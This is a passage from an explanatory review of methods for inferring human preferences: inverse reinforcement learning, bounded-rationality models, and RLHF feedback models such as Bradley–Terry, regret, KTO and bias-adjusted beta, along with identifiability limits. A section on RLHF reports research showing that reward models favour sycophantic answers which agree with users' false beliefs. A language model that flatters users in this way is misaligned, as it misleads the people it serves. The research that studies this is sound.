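Evidence cited by Kim and colleagues suggests that people's foresight is limited and varies from moment to moment. People plan less far ahead under time pressure, and may stop exploring a course of action once it leads through a large loss. A fixed planning horizon can still work well. A model of Google Maps routes with a ten-step horizon predicted at least as well as one with no limit. Kim and colleagues wanted a horizon that could change with the situation.

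The starting point is a standard method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The policy chooses actions, with no limit on how far ahead it plans. The discriminator learns to tell those actions from the actions of the person being modelled, and gives higher rewards to actions that are typical of the person. The policy then learns to earn those rewards, which makes it behave more like the person. After this process has been repeated, the resulting rewards are the estimate of what the person wants.

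The new method, SC-AIRL (for "state-conditional"), still learns one reward function for each person but trains four policies on it. Each policy has its own planning depth. For people crossing a road, the depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. For people driving on a highway, they were 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. During training, the discriminator compares the person's actions with an equal mixture of the four policies. The program then freezes the reward and the policies and fits a third component, the router, which assigns a probability to each depth in each state:

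P(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) × π^h(a | s)

Here π^h is the policy with depth h, and p(h | s) is the router's weight for that depth. If the router gives a weight of 0.7 to a policy that waits 40 percent of the time and 0.3 to one that waits 20 percent of the time, the predicted chance of waiting is 34 percent. The program chooses the weights that make the person's recorded actions most probable.

Each policy has a critic, a network that estimates the value of whatever lies beyond the policy's depth, so the depths are not strict cut-offs. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were perfect, the depth would make no difference to the policy's training. The critic learns from limited experience, so its estimate is imperfect, and the depth determines how much the policy relies on that estimate rather than on rewards it has received.

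Kim and colleagues tested the method on two simulated road tasks. In the first, 52 people guided a figure across roads with moving cars, with 30 seconds for each attempt. They scored points for progress and for finishing early, and lost points for collisions. In the second, 47 people overtook other cars on a three-lane highway, where points accumulated with the square of their speed. This encouraged risk, and 72 percent of the drives ended in a collision. The researchers fitted the models to each person separately and tested them on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training.

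The table gives each model's top-choice accuracy, which is how often the action it rated most probable was the one the person took.

| Model | Crossing a road | Overtaking on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each attempt | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

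SC-AIRL was more accurate than every other method that learned a reward. It also behaved more like the participants when it controlled the figure itself. At the roadside, standard AIRL waited 15.5 percentage points less than people did, and SC-AIRL reduced this gap to 4.9 points.

### Better prediction with much the same reward

Plain imitation, which trains a network to copy the person's actions without inferring any reward, predicted better still. On the highway, though, participants left the controls alone in 79.4 percent of the test states, so a rule that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched plain imitation and beaten SC-AIRL. The case for inferring a reward therefore has to rest on what the reward reveals about the person or on how well it predicts their behaviour in new circumstances, rather than on predicting more behaviour of the same kind.

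SC-AIRL's rewards were also similar to those of standard AIRL. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods' rewards for all five actions in each state and found an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Runs of the same method with different random starting points agreed about as well. Their correlations for crossing were about 0.80 for SC-AIRL and 0.85 for standard AIRL, and for overtaking about 0.87 and 0.83. Most of the disagreement between the methods could therefore be variation between training runs.

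Kim and colleagues sorted the crossing states into ten groups, by whether the figure was on the road and how close the cars were. Participants waited more often than they moved forward in six of the groups, but the SC-AIRL reward favoured moving forward in all ten. A good reward estimate should show this pattern if people want to get across and wait only because of the cars. But the standard method's reward did too, so modelling limited foresight was not needed here to separate what people want from what they do.

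The program fits the router after freezing the reward, so nothing the router learns about a person's foresight can change the estimate of what they want. In one highway run, standard AIRL had an accuracy of 0.624, an equal mixture of the four policies reached 0.688, and the router raised this to 0.720. The router therefore contributed a third of the gain in that run without changing the reward estimate.

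A model can therefore predict people's choices better without inferring a different reward, let alone a more accurate one. The two methods share most of their design and could share errors, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Kim and colleagues do not treat the learned reward as the participants' true reward, and they advise against transferring it to environments that work differently.

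It is also uncertain whether the inferred depths measure how far people think ahead. When a vehicle was near, the average inferred depth fell in the crossing task but rose on the highway. Drivers who rated their actions as more impulsive tended to have a larger highway shift, with a correlation of 0.29, or 0.42 after adjusting for task score. But the ranking of drivers by this shift was only weakly reproducible, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.28 between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure more directly by putting the same person under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred depth falls.

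### A simplified picture of the scene

People also save effort by leaving things out. A driver who is overtaking has to think about the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a person who picks a set of objects C to think about, plans perfectly as if nothing else existed, and then acts in the real scene. The probability of picking a set is:

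P(C | s) ∝ exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C) )

V(s, π_C) is the value that the resulting plan π_C really achieves, and |C| is the number of objects in the set, so each object adds 1 to the mental effort. H is the person's bias towards or away from certain kinds of object. For instance, someone who learned to drive in a warm climate may tend to overlook ice.

In a simulated example, a driver gains 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice itself carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. A driver who attends to everything avoids both patches of ice on the road. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch and avoids the second. A driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

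An observer who assumes full attention may conclude that such drivers like ice, or at least don't mind it. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a simulated inattentive driver this way. They gave the program the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust the driver's noise and discount factor. The best fit was still poor. The inattentive driver visited two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted one mostly visited only the first, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

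This shows only that two bonuses were not enough; another reward function could still fit the driver's behaviour. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability reproduces any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. But such a reward only restates how often the driver takes each action, and would poorly predict what they would do after noticing the ice.

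Attention-aware inverse planning takes the reward as known and estimates the bias. For each possible bias, the program adds up the probability of the observed driving over all the sets of objects that the driver might have had in mind, then chooses the bias that makes the driving most probable. Among 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, so their behaviour gives little evidence of what that bias is.

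The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving for each. A trained program drove the car in these tests, so they do not show that the method can measure real people's attention. In the model, the driver is aware of the same objects throughout a drive, whereas a real driver may notice the ice halfway through. Reddy and colleagues' method for false beliefs has two stages, and this work covers only the first. Using the estimated bias to infer unknown wants remains for future research.

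### Errors that persist

In the Boltzmann model, each choice is an independent random draw, so a mistake today does not make the same mistake more likely tomorrow. People often repeat mistakes, out of habit or because their limits stay the same. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) notes that repeated suboptimal actions cause errors in inference methods that assume mistakes are random noise.

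Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, move the randomness from single choices to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total discounted reward that a person following policy π can expect. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but a person with a bad policy keeps it. Each observed action therefore helps reveal the person's policy and predict their later actions.

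Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. With the reward known, the standard model still predicts route B for the fifth day. In a version with only two routes, suppose that B is better by one unit and β = 1. The standard model gives route A a 27 percent chance every day. Under the policy distribution, with the consistency setting Laidlaw and Dragan used in most of their experiments, the chance is 33 percent on the first day, 79 percent after one walk by route A, and 95 percent after four.

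The two models also lead to different conclusions about what the person wants. Suppose an observer knows that one of two routes, A or B, is better for the person by one unit, and starts out thinking each equally likely to be the better one. After seeing the person take route A four times, an observer who assumes independent errors is 98 percent sure that the person values A more. An observer who allows for persistent errors is only 71 percent sure, because the last three walks may come from the same habit as the first.

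Computing the distribution exactly is impractical because it covers every possible policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy. They rewarded the network for producing policies that were both good and varied. They tested it on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Within one game of about three minutes, it adapted to each player and predicted their moves nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games. The standard Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing.

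As on the highway, inaction inflates these results. Most of the recorded moves were "stay", so a model could do well just by predicting it. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those moves out, the Boltzmann model improved, but the policy distribution still predicted better. A version with no information about the reward, which had done nearly as well with those moves included, now did poorly. This is evidence that knowing what players want helps to predict moves other than "stay".

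The game set the players' goal, so the experiment did not test reward inference. Laidlaw and Dragan expect a better behavioural model to improve reward inference, but Kim and colleagues' results show that this is not guaranteed. A person who always walks by route A may also have a reason that the observer has left out of the model.

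## What changes when people give comparisons and ratings instead of demonstrations?

Judging which of two drives was better is easier than driving well. Researchers therefore often ask people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it, and developers of language models rely on such judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Raters don't need to be able to write a good answer, but inferring what they want from their choices still requires a model of how they choose.

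### A comparison is a choice with two options

The usual model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two actions, β = 1, and each answer's reward in place of its Q-value. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. For any β, it is logistic(β [r(A) − r(B)]).

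The program fits the rewards by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best fit with β = 1 is a reward gap of ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

Other kinds of feedback fit the same pattern with different sets of options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) treats a demonstration as a series of choices among actions, and an emergency stop as a choice of when to halt a robot. The probability of a stop at time t is proportional to exp(β × the reward earned up to t).

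Reward inference from comparisons shares the weaknesses of the Boltzmann model it relies on. Raters may compare something other than total reward, value gains and losses unevenly, or answer some questions less reliably than others. Researchers have tried to correct each of these errors.

### Judging rewards or judging decisions

In robotics and games, people usually compare two short clips of behaviour. The standard assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the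 reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the decisions in a clip by their regret, which is the total value lost through the actions taken:

regret = Σ_t [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

V\* is the value of the state to a perfect planner, and Q\* is the optimal Q-value of the action shown in the clip. An optimal action has zero regret. The probability of preferring clip 1 is logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1), so this is still a Boltzmann choice between two options.

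Suppose that every step has a reward of −1 and that a van takes two steps in each of two clips, towards its destination in the first and away from it in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer the first. But each step away lengthens the journey by two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts a 98 percent chance that the person will prefer the first clip.

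The two models also differ in how much comparisons can show about which action is best. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, and a risky action has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A person who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11 to them. Those rankings don't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is only if the prize is worth more than 10. Someone who goes by regret prefers the safe action if the prize is worth 9 and the risky one if it is worth 11, however the gamble turns out. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best, whereas comparisons based on partial return sometimes do not.

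To test which model describes people better, 50 participants learned a delivery game in which every object had a known dollar value, then gave 1,812 preferences between clips. Each model was judged by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded preference. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 percent, so regret was the better model but still a weak predictor. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which the game was designed to make difficult.

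When the program learned the rewards from only a few of these comparisons, the regret model led to near-perfect play more often than the partial-return model did. With many comparisons, both models succeeded every time. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than moving at random.

The distinction has mattered less for language models. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that RLHF usually treats a whole answer as a single decision, which removes most of the difference between the partial return and regret models. According to them, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) derives the standard training method from either model. Only the derivation from partial return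 has to set the discount factor to zero arbitrarily. The choice of model would matter more if raters compared long tasks with many steps.

### Borrowing a value function from prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, changed how the model values an answer. Their starting point was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that applies the Bradley–Terry formula without training a separate reward model. DPO uses the language model itself to define the reward of an answer y to a prompt x:

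r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the language model being trained and π_ref is the model before this training. An answer has a positive reward if training has made it more probable. DPO multiplies the rewards by a constant and adjusts the model until the answers raters preferred have higher rewards than the ones they rejected.

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, doesn't need pairs. It learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, which are cheaper to collect. From prospect theory it takes the idea that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point:

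value of a good answer = λ_D × logistic(β [r(x, y) − z₀])

value of a bad answer = λ_U × logistic(β [z₀ − r(x, y)])

The reference point z₀ is the average reward of the model's own answers. Training increases the total value by making good answers more probable and bad answers less probable, relative to that average. Here β sets how quickly the value levels off and is not the rationality parameter. λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad answers count, respectively.

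KTO did as well as or better than DPO on language models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 40.0 percent after DPO and 53.5 percent after KTO. It still scored 50.0 percent when KTO used only one answer from each pair, which halved the data.

These results do not show that prospect theory describes raters. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out its weighting of probabilities, because a rater never sees how likely a language model is to give each answer. Their default setting also has no loss aversion, since the weights on good and bad answers, λ_D and λ_U, are both 1. When they made bad answers count twice as much as good ones, close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found for money, the mathematics score fell to 47.0 percent and a reasoning score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 percent, although a programming score rose slightly. They recommend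 giving good answers equal or somewhat greater weight for most purposes, and suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as avoiding toxic language. The best weights therefore depend on the task as well as on how raters feel about losses.

The reference point and the levelling-off did help. The mathematics score fell to 49.5 percent without the reference point, and to 42.0 percent with a straight line in place of the logistic curve. But this benefit can be explained without psychology. The logistic curve is almost flat at its ends, so an answer with an extreme reward hardly affects training. If someone has marked an answer as good but β(r − z₀) is −5, the slope is only about a thirty-eighth of its maximum. Such labels are often mistakes, and KTO largely ignores them, but it may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

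Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the one for how people judge text. They tested the quality of the trained models' answers, but not whether the rewards matched what the raters wanted.

### A separate beta for each kind of feedback

Researchers often set β to 1 for every kind of feedback, although steering a robot is usually harder than comparing two of its routes. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β from feedback given under known reward functions. In grid simulations, they gave the simulated person four different reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback for each. They chose the β that made this feedback most probable, then used it to infer a new, unknown reward function. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than β = 1 and nearly as well as the true value.

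Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an observer knows that one of two routes is better for a person by one unit, but not which one. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen route by exp(β). If the person's β is 1, they pick the worse route 27 percent of the time. After one mistake, an observer who assumes β = 5 will be 99.3 percent sure of the wrong answer, while an observer who assumes β = 0.2 will be only 55 percent sure. The observer with the lower estimate needs more evidence, but is less likely to act confidently on an error.

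A wrong β did more than rescale the rewards here, because the program chose from a fixed set of 1,000 reward functions and could not freely adjust the scale. Combining kinds of feedback can also cause errors that rescaling the rewards cannot correct. If the assumed β is correct for comparisons but too high for demonstrations, clumsy demonstrations will get too much weight.

Fitting β can also partly correct for a systematic bias. Ghosal and colleagues found that it improved reward inference for simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared only about the most intense moments. It did not help with optimism, because the best β varied between reward functions and a value fitted on the practice tasks did not carry over. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann formula fitted the behaviour well and β was stable, but inference was still less accurate because nearly every reward function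 explained the behaviour equally well.

β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should request. Demonstrations were the most informative kind from a very reliable person, because they involve a choice among many options, but comparisons were more informative from an unreliable person, even when β was the same for demonstrations and comparisons. In a study where seven people demonstrated routes using slippery controls, fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, though seven people are too few to establish the size of the benefit.

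### A separate beta for each answer

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Horter and colleagues, sets β separately for every comparison. Raters can be reliable on most questions and predictably wrong on a few. For example, after reading that Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice, most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

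For each comparison, a language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The program then sets:

β = logistic(k (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the score at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is close to either 1 or 0 for most scores. A choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002.

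D applies to the answer the rater chose, not to the question. A rater who answers the Linda question correctly has resisted the bias, so that choice should count fully. When Horter and colleagues instead scored only how likely each question was to provoke a bias, the trained model gave the sound answer 9.4 percent of the time on a small set of questions, no better than with a fixed β. Scoring the chosen answers raised this to 54.6 percent.

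The larger experiment used about 29,000 multiple-choice test cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to two options, a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to tune Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before tuning, Mistral-7B chose the sound answer 42.4 percent of the time. After tuning, this fell to about 1.7 percent when β was fixed, whether at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, but rose to 67.6 percent when β was adjusted for bias. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

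A fixed β fails when most labels favour the biased answer, because it changes the size of the reward difference but not its sign. Let g be the reward of the biased answer minus the reward of the sound one. If three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, the best fit makes logistic(βg) equal to 0.75, so g = ln 3 / β. That is 1.1 if β is 1 and 11 if β is 0.1. Because g is positive for every positive β, tuning pushes the language model towards the biased answer. A random β for each question also failed, because it did not distinguish between sound and biased labels.

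Now let the biased labels have one value, β_b, and the sound labels another, β_s. For every four labels on a question, the program minimises:

−3 log logistic(β_b g) − log logistic(−β_s g)

At g = 0, the slope of this expression is (β_s − 3β_b)/2. The expression has a single minimum, so if β_s is more than three times β_b, the minimum lies at a negative g and the sound answer gets the higher reward. With θ = 0.4 and k = 30, scores of 0.36 for the sound choice and 0.44 for the biased one are far enough apart to meet this condition. A larger majority of biased labels requires a wider gap between the scores. When five labels in six were biased, the tuned model chose the sound answer 53.5 percent of the time. When the labels were evenly split, it did so 82.7 percent of the time. With a fixed β, the figure for evenly split labels was 47.9 percent, close to the 50 percent that the formula predicts.

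Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the same problem, where a user holds a false belief and raters may prefer an answer that agrees with it. They proved that, if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the learned reward favours agreeing answers on average exactly when the raters' log-odds of preferring those answers average above zero. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. The average can favour the correction even when most raters prefer most of the agreeing answers. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing answers, and prefer nine of these to the correction 60 percent of the time but the tenth only 1 percent of the time. The nine contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is negative and the correction scores higher than the agreeing answers do on average. A fixed β divides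 every reward gap by the same number, so it cannot change the sign of the average.

There is evidence that real reward models have this fault. Shapira and colleagues took many prompts that contained a false belief and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

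The experiments of Horter and colleagues are further from practice. They simulated the raters and used only questions with known right answers, whereas raters of language models often compare answers to questions without one. They also used known answers to choose k and θ, and a few labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. Most importantly, the method works only if the judge can recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, results improved by over 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it identified with less than 55 percent accuracy. Since β is close to zero for most choices that the judge classifies as biased, the method largely amounts to discarding those choices.

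This could be called paternalistic, because a language model determines which of people's stated preferences to treat as accurate. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. They add that biases that help people think quickly should be examined before they enter a system whose answers many users will accept with little question.

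The reply is convincing for the Linda question, where the popular answer breaks a rule of probability, but less so where the supposed bias might be a preference, such as a strong dislike of losses. The experiments limited the method to suitable cases by drawing every question from a collection designed to elicit known biases. A developer who applied the method to ordinary ratings would have to trust the judge to recognise which cases are suitable.

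### Changing the question to fit the model

Researchers can also reduce the mismatch between people and the assumed model by keeping the model fixed and getting people's answers to fit it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with comparisons of clips from a delivery game much like the one in the regret study. They say this changes only how people turn their wants into answers, not what they want. In the experiments, the game set the rewards and participants learned them beforehand, so the study could not show whether such methods would also change what people want in ordinary life.

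They tried three methods. The first showed people each clip's partial return or regret, which is possible only when the rewards are already known. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it in their answers. The third and simplest changed the wording of the question. A neutral version asked "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return version asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret version asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

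| Method | Model to fit | Did answers fit the model better? | Did the learned rewards lead to better play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
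| Training in a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

The entries in the last column rest on the researchers' reading of performance curves, without a statistical test. In one of them, people trained to judge by partial return followed that model closely, but the rewards inferred from their answers led to worse play than the rewards inferred from untrained people's answers. A better fit to the model therefore does not guarantee better rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse play to the identifiability problems of partial return.

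Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret is tiring. People trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to use partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already judged more by regret than by partial return.

Rewording a question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to control. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one new question significantly shifted people's answers towards a model other than the intended one. The samples were also small and selective, with nine participants per wording after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

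Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that asking people different questions could yield complementary information. A person who judges by results can tell a program that winning a lottery is better than losing, while a person who judges by decisions can tell it that the ticket was not worth buying.

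## Can the model be learned from data instead of assumed?

All the behavioural models so far start from an assumption about how people choose. Data can then be used to estimate parameters, such as how impatient or noisy a person is, but cannot correct a wrong assumption. A neural network could instead learn the whole mapping from reward function to behaviour, including biases that nobody has named yet. However, the observer sees only behaviour and would have to infer both the reward function and the behavioural model from it.

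### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot separate a person's reward function from their behavioural model without further assumptions. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so more observation would add nothing. A behavioural model f and a reward function R fit the policy if f(R) = π. The policy rules out no reward function, because a model that returns π for every reward fits with any R.

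Suppose that a person can have tea or coffee each morning and always takes tea. At least three pairs fit this behaviour:

| Behavioural model | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice | What an assistant maximising this reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
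| Takes tea out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

Adding noise doesn't help, because under the Boltzmann formula the chance of choosing tea depends only on β times the difference in reward. A person with β = 2 who values tea one unit more than the alternative chooses tea 88 percent of the time, and so does a person with β = −2 who values tea one unit less.

Watching the person in new situations can reduce partial identifiability when the behavioural model is correct, but it can't determine their preferences when the model must be learned too. Someone who prefers tea to juice and juice to coffee, and always takes the best drink available, makes the same choice from every menu as someone who has the opposite ranking and always takes the worst.

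An assistant that cannot tell such people apart can do a lot of harm. Its regret is the value lost by not acting optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, bringing the wrong drink can reduce the reward by 2. An assistant that chooses by tossing a coin then loses 1 on average whichever drink the person wants, and any rule that favours one drink loses more on average when the person wants the other.

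### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Choosing the worst drink on purpose seems a needlessly complicated explanation for why someone drinks tea. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this intuition with the most general measure of simplicity they knew, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

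A model and reward that together produce the policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself, because a program that produces the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the model to the reward", to produce the policy. A program that produces the policy also needs only a short addition to produce an absurd pair. For example, it can set the reward to 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and add a model that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair implies that every mistake was exactly what the person wanted. If the shortest program for the policy has a million bits and each addition takes 100 bits, every fitting pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and the absurd pairs take at most 1,000,100.

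These lengths depend on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true pair could be one character long. The result holds for languages that can express operations such as "take the highest" briefly. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't make the principle work, because the model of pure habit takes no longer to run than the policy.

A program can also turn the true pair into one with the opposite reward function by reversing the sign of the reward and making the behavioural model reverse it back. Because this takes only two sign changes, the new pair is almost exactly as simple as the true one, but an assistant that maximised its reward would do what the person least wants.

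Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy gives the price a person would pay in each case, but not how much of that price is due to a mistake.

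This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because a pair can contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to produce that policy. For example, the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe determine what would have happened in circumstances that never arose, yet they may also be the shortest description of what did happen. If something like a reward and a planner really does generate people's behaviour, the true pair could be among the simplest, although its twin would be too.

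### Assumptions that separate the explanations

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, besides a preference for simplicity, people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observations of behaviour alone cannot establish them.

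They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice stays in. If she is judging by the cards, she expects to win, so she wants the money, but if she is judging by Bob's manner, she expects to lose, so she may want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites. We could find out which is right by reading the algorithm in Alice's head, but only if we knew which parts of it represented the cards and Bob's confidence. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, if we assume she tries to get what she wants.

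A precise version of that assumption excludes some of the absurd pairs. If a behavioural model must do fairly well for any reward function a person might have, it can't pick the worst option or ignore the rewards. But it could still be a perfect planner, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Excluding that pair requires a further assumption about which reward functions are likely. Another approach is to observe the person when the reward is known. Suppose an experimenter pays the tea drinker well to choose coffee, and the person chooses coffee. This is evidence against both the model of habit and the model that picks the lowest reward, since both predicted tea. But to apply this result to ordinary mornings, the observer must assume that the person chooses the same way when nobody is paying.

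*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why such experiments can reveal more than watching. It models a person with biased perception who repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns which one pays most often. The observer sees the choices but not the payouts. If the person mistakes half of all losses for wins, a machine that pays 40 percent of the time will seem to pay 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent of the time. An unbiased person whose machines all really paid at the rates the biased person perceives would make each choice with exactly the same probability, so the observer could not tell the two people apart, however many choices they saw.

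An observer who can control the payouts may do better. Someone with confirmation bias dismisses losses more readily the more they trust a machine. If the observer forces a long run of losses, an unbiased person will abandon the machine while the biased one keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues proved that the observer can make this test as reliable as they like if the person's initial trust is strong enough. But the test cannot detect a bias that makes someone overlook some wins but recognise every loss, because that person sees forced losses just as an unbiased person does.

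### Two ways to learn the behavioural model

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) presents two algorithms, one that assumes near-optimal choice and one that uses known rewards. Both use a neural network as the behavioural model, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network's layers imitate the repeated Bellman update by combining the values of neighbouring squares to get the value of each move and then keeping the highest. Training determines how the values combine, so the network can learn to plan as an overconfident person would, as if actions failed less often than they do.

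The network is *differentiable*, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change to any number inside it, or to any reward, would change the predicted policy. The program can therefore fit observed behaviour by adjusting the network, the rewards or both.

The known-reward algorithm needs some tasks where the person's reward function is known. It keeps those rewards fixed and trains the network to predict what the person does. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards for the remaining tasks, where they are unknown, until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

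The joint algorithm works without known rewards by assuming that people are close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks and uses that network to make a first estimate of the rewards. Then it adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Because the network starts out optimal, training should change it only enough to account for the person's biases.

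Both algorithms assume that the person plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

### What the two algorithms achieved

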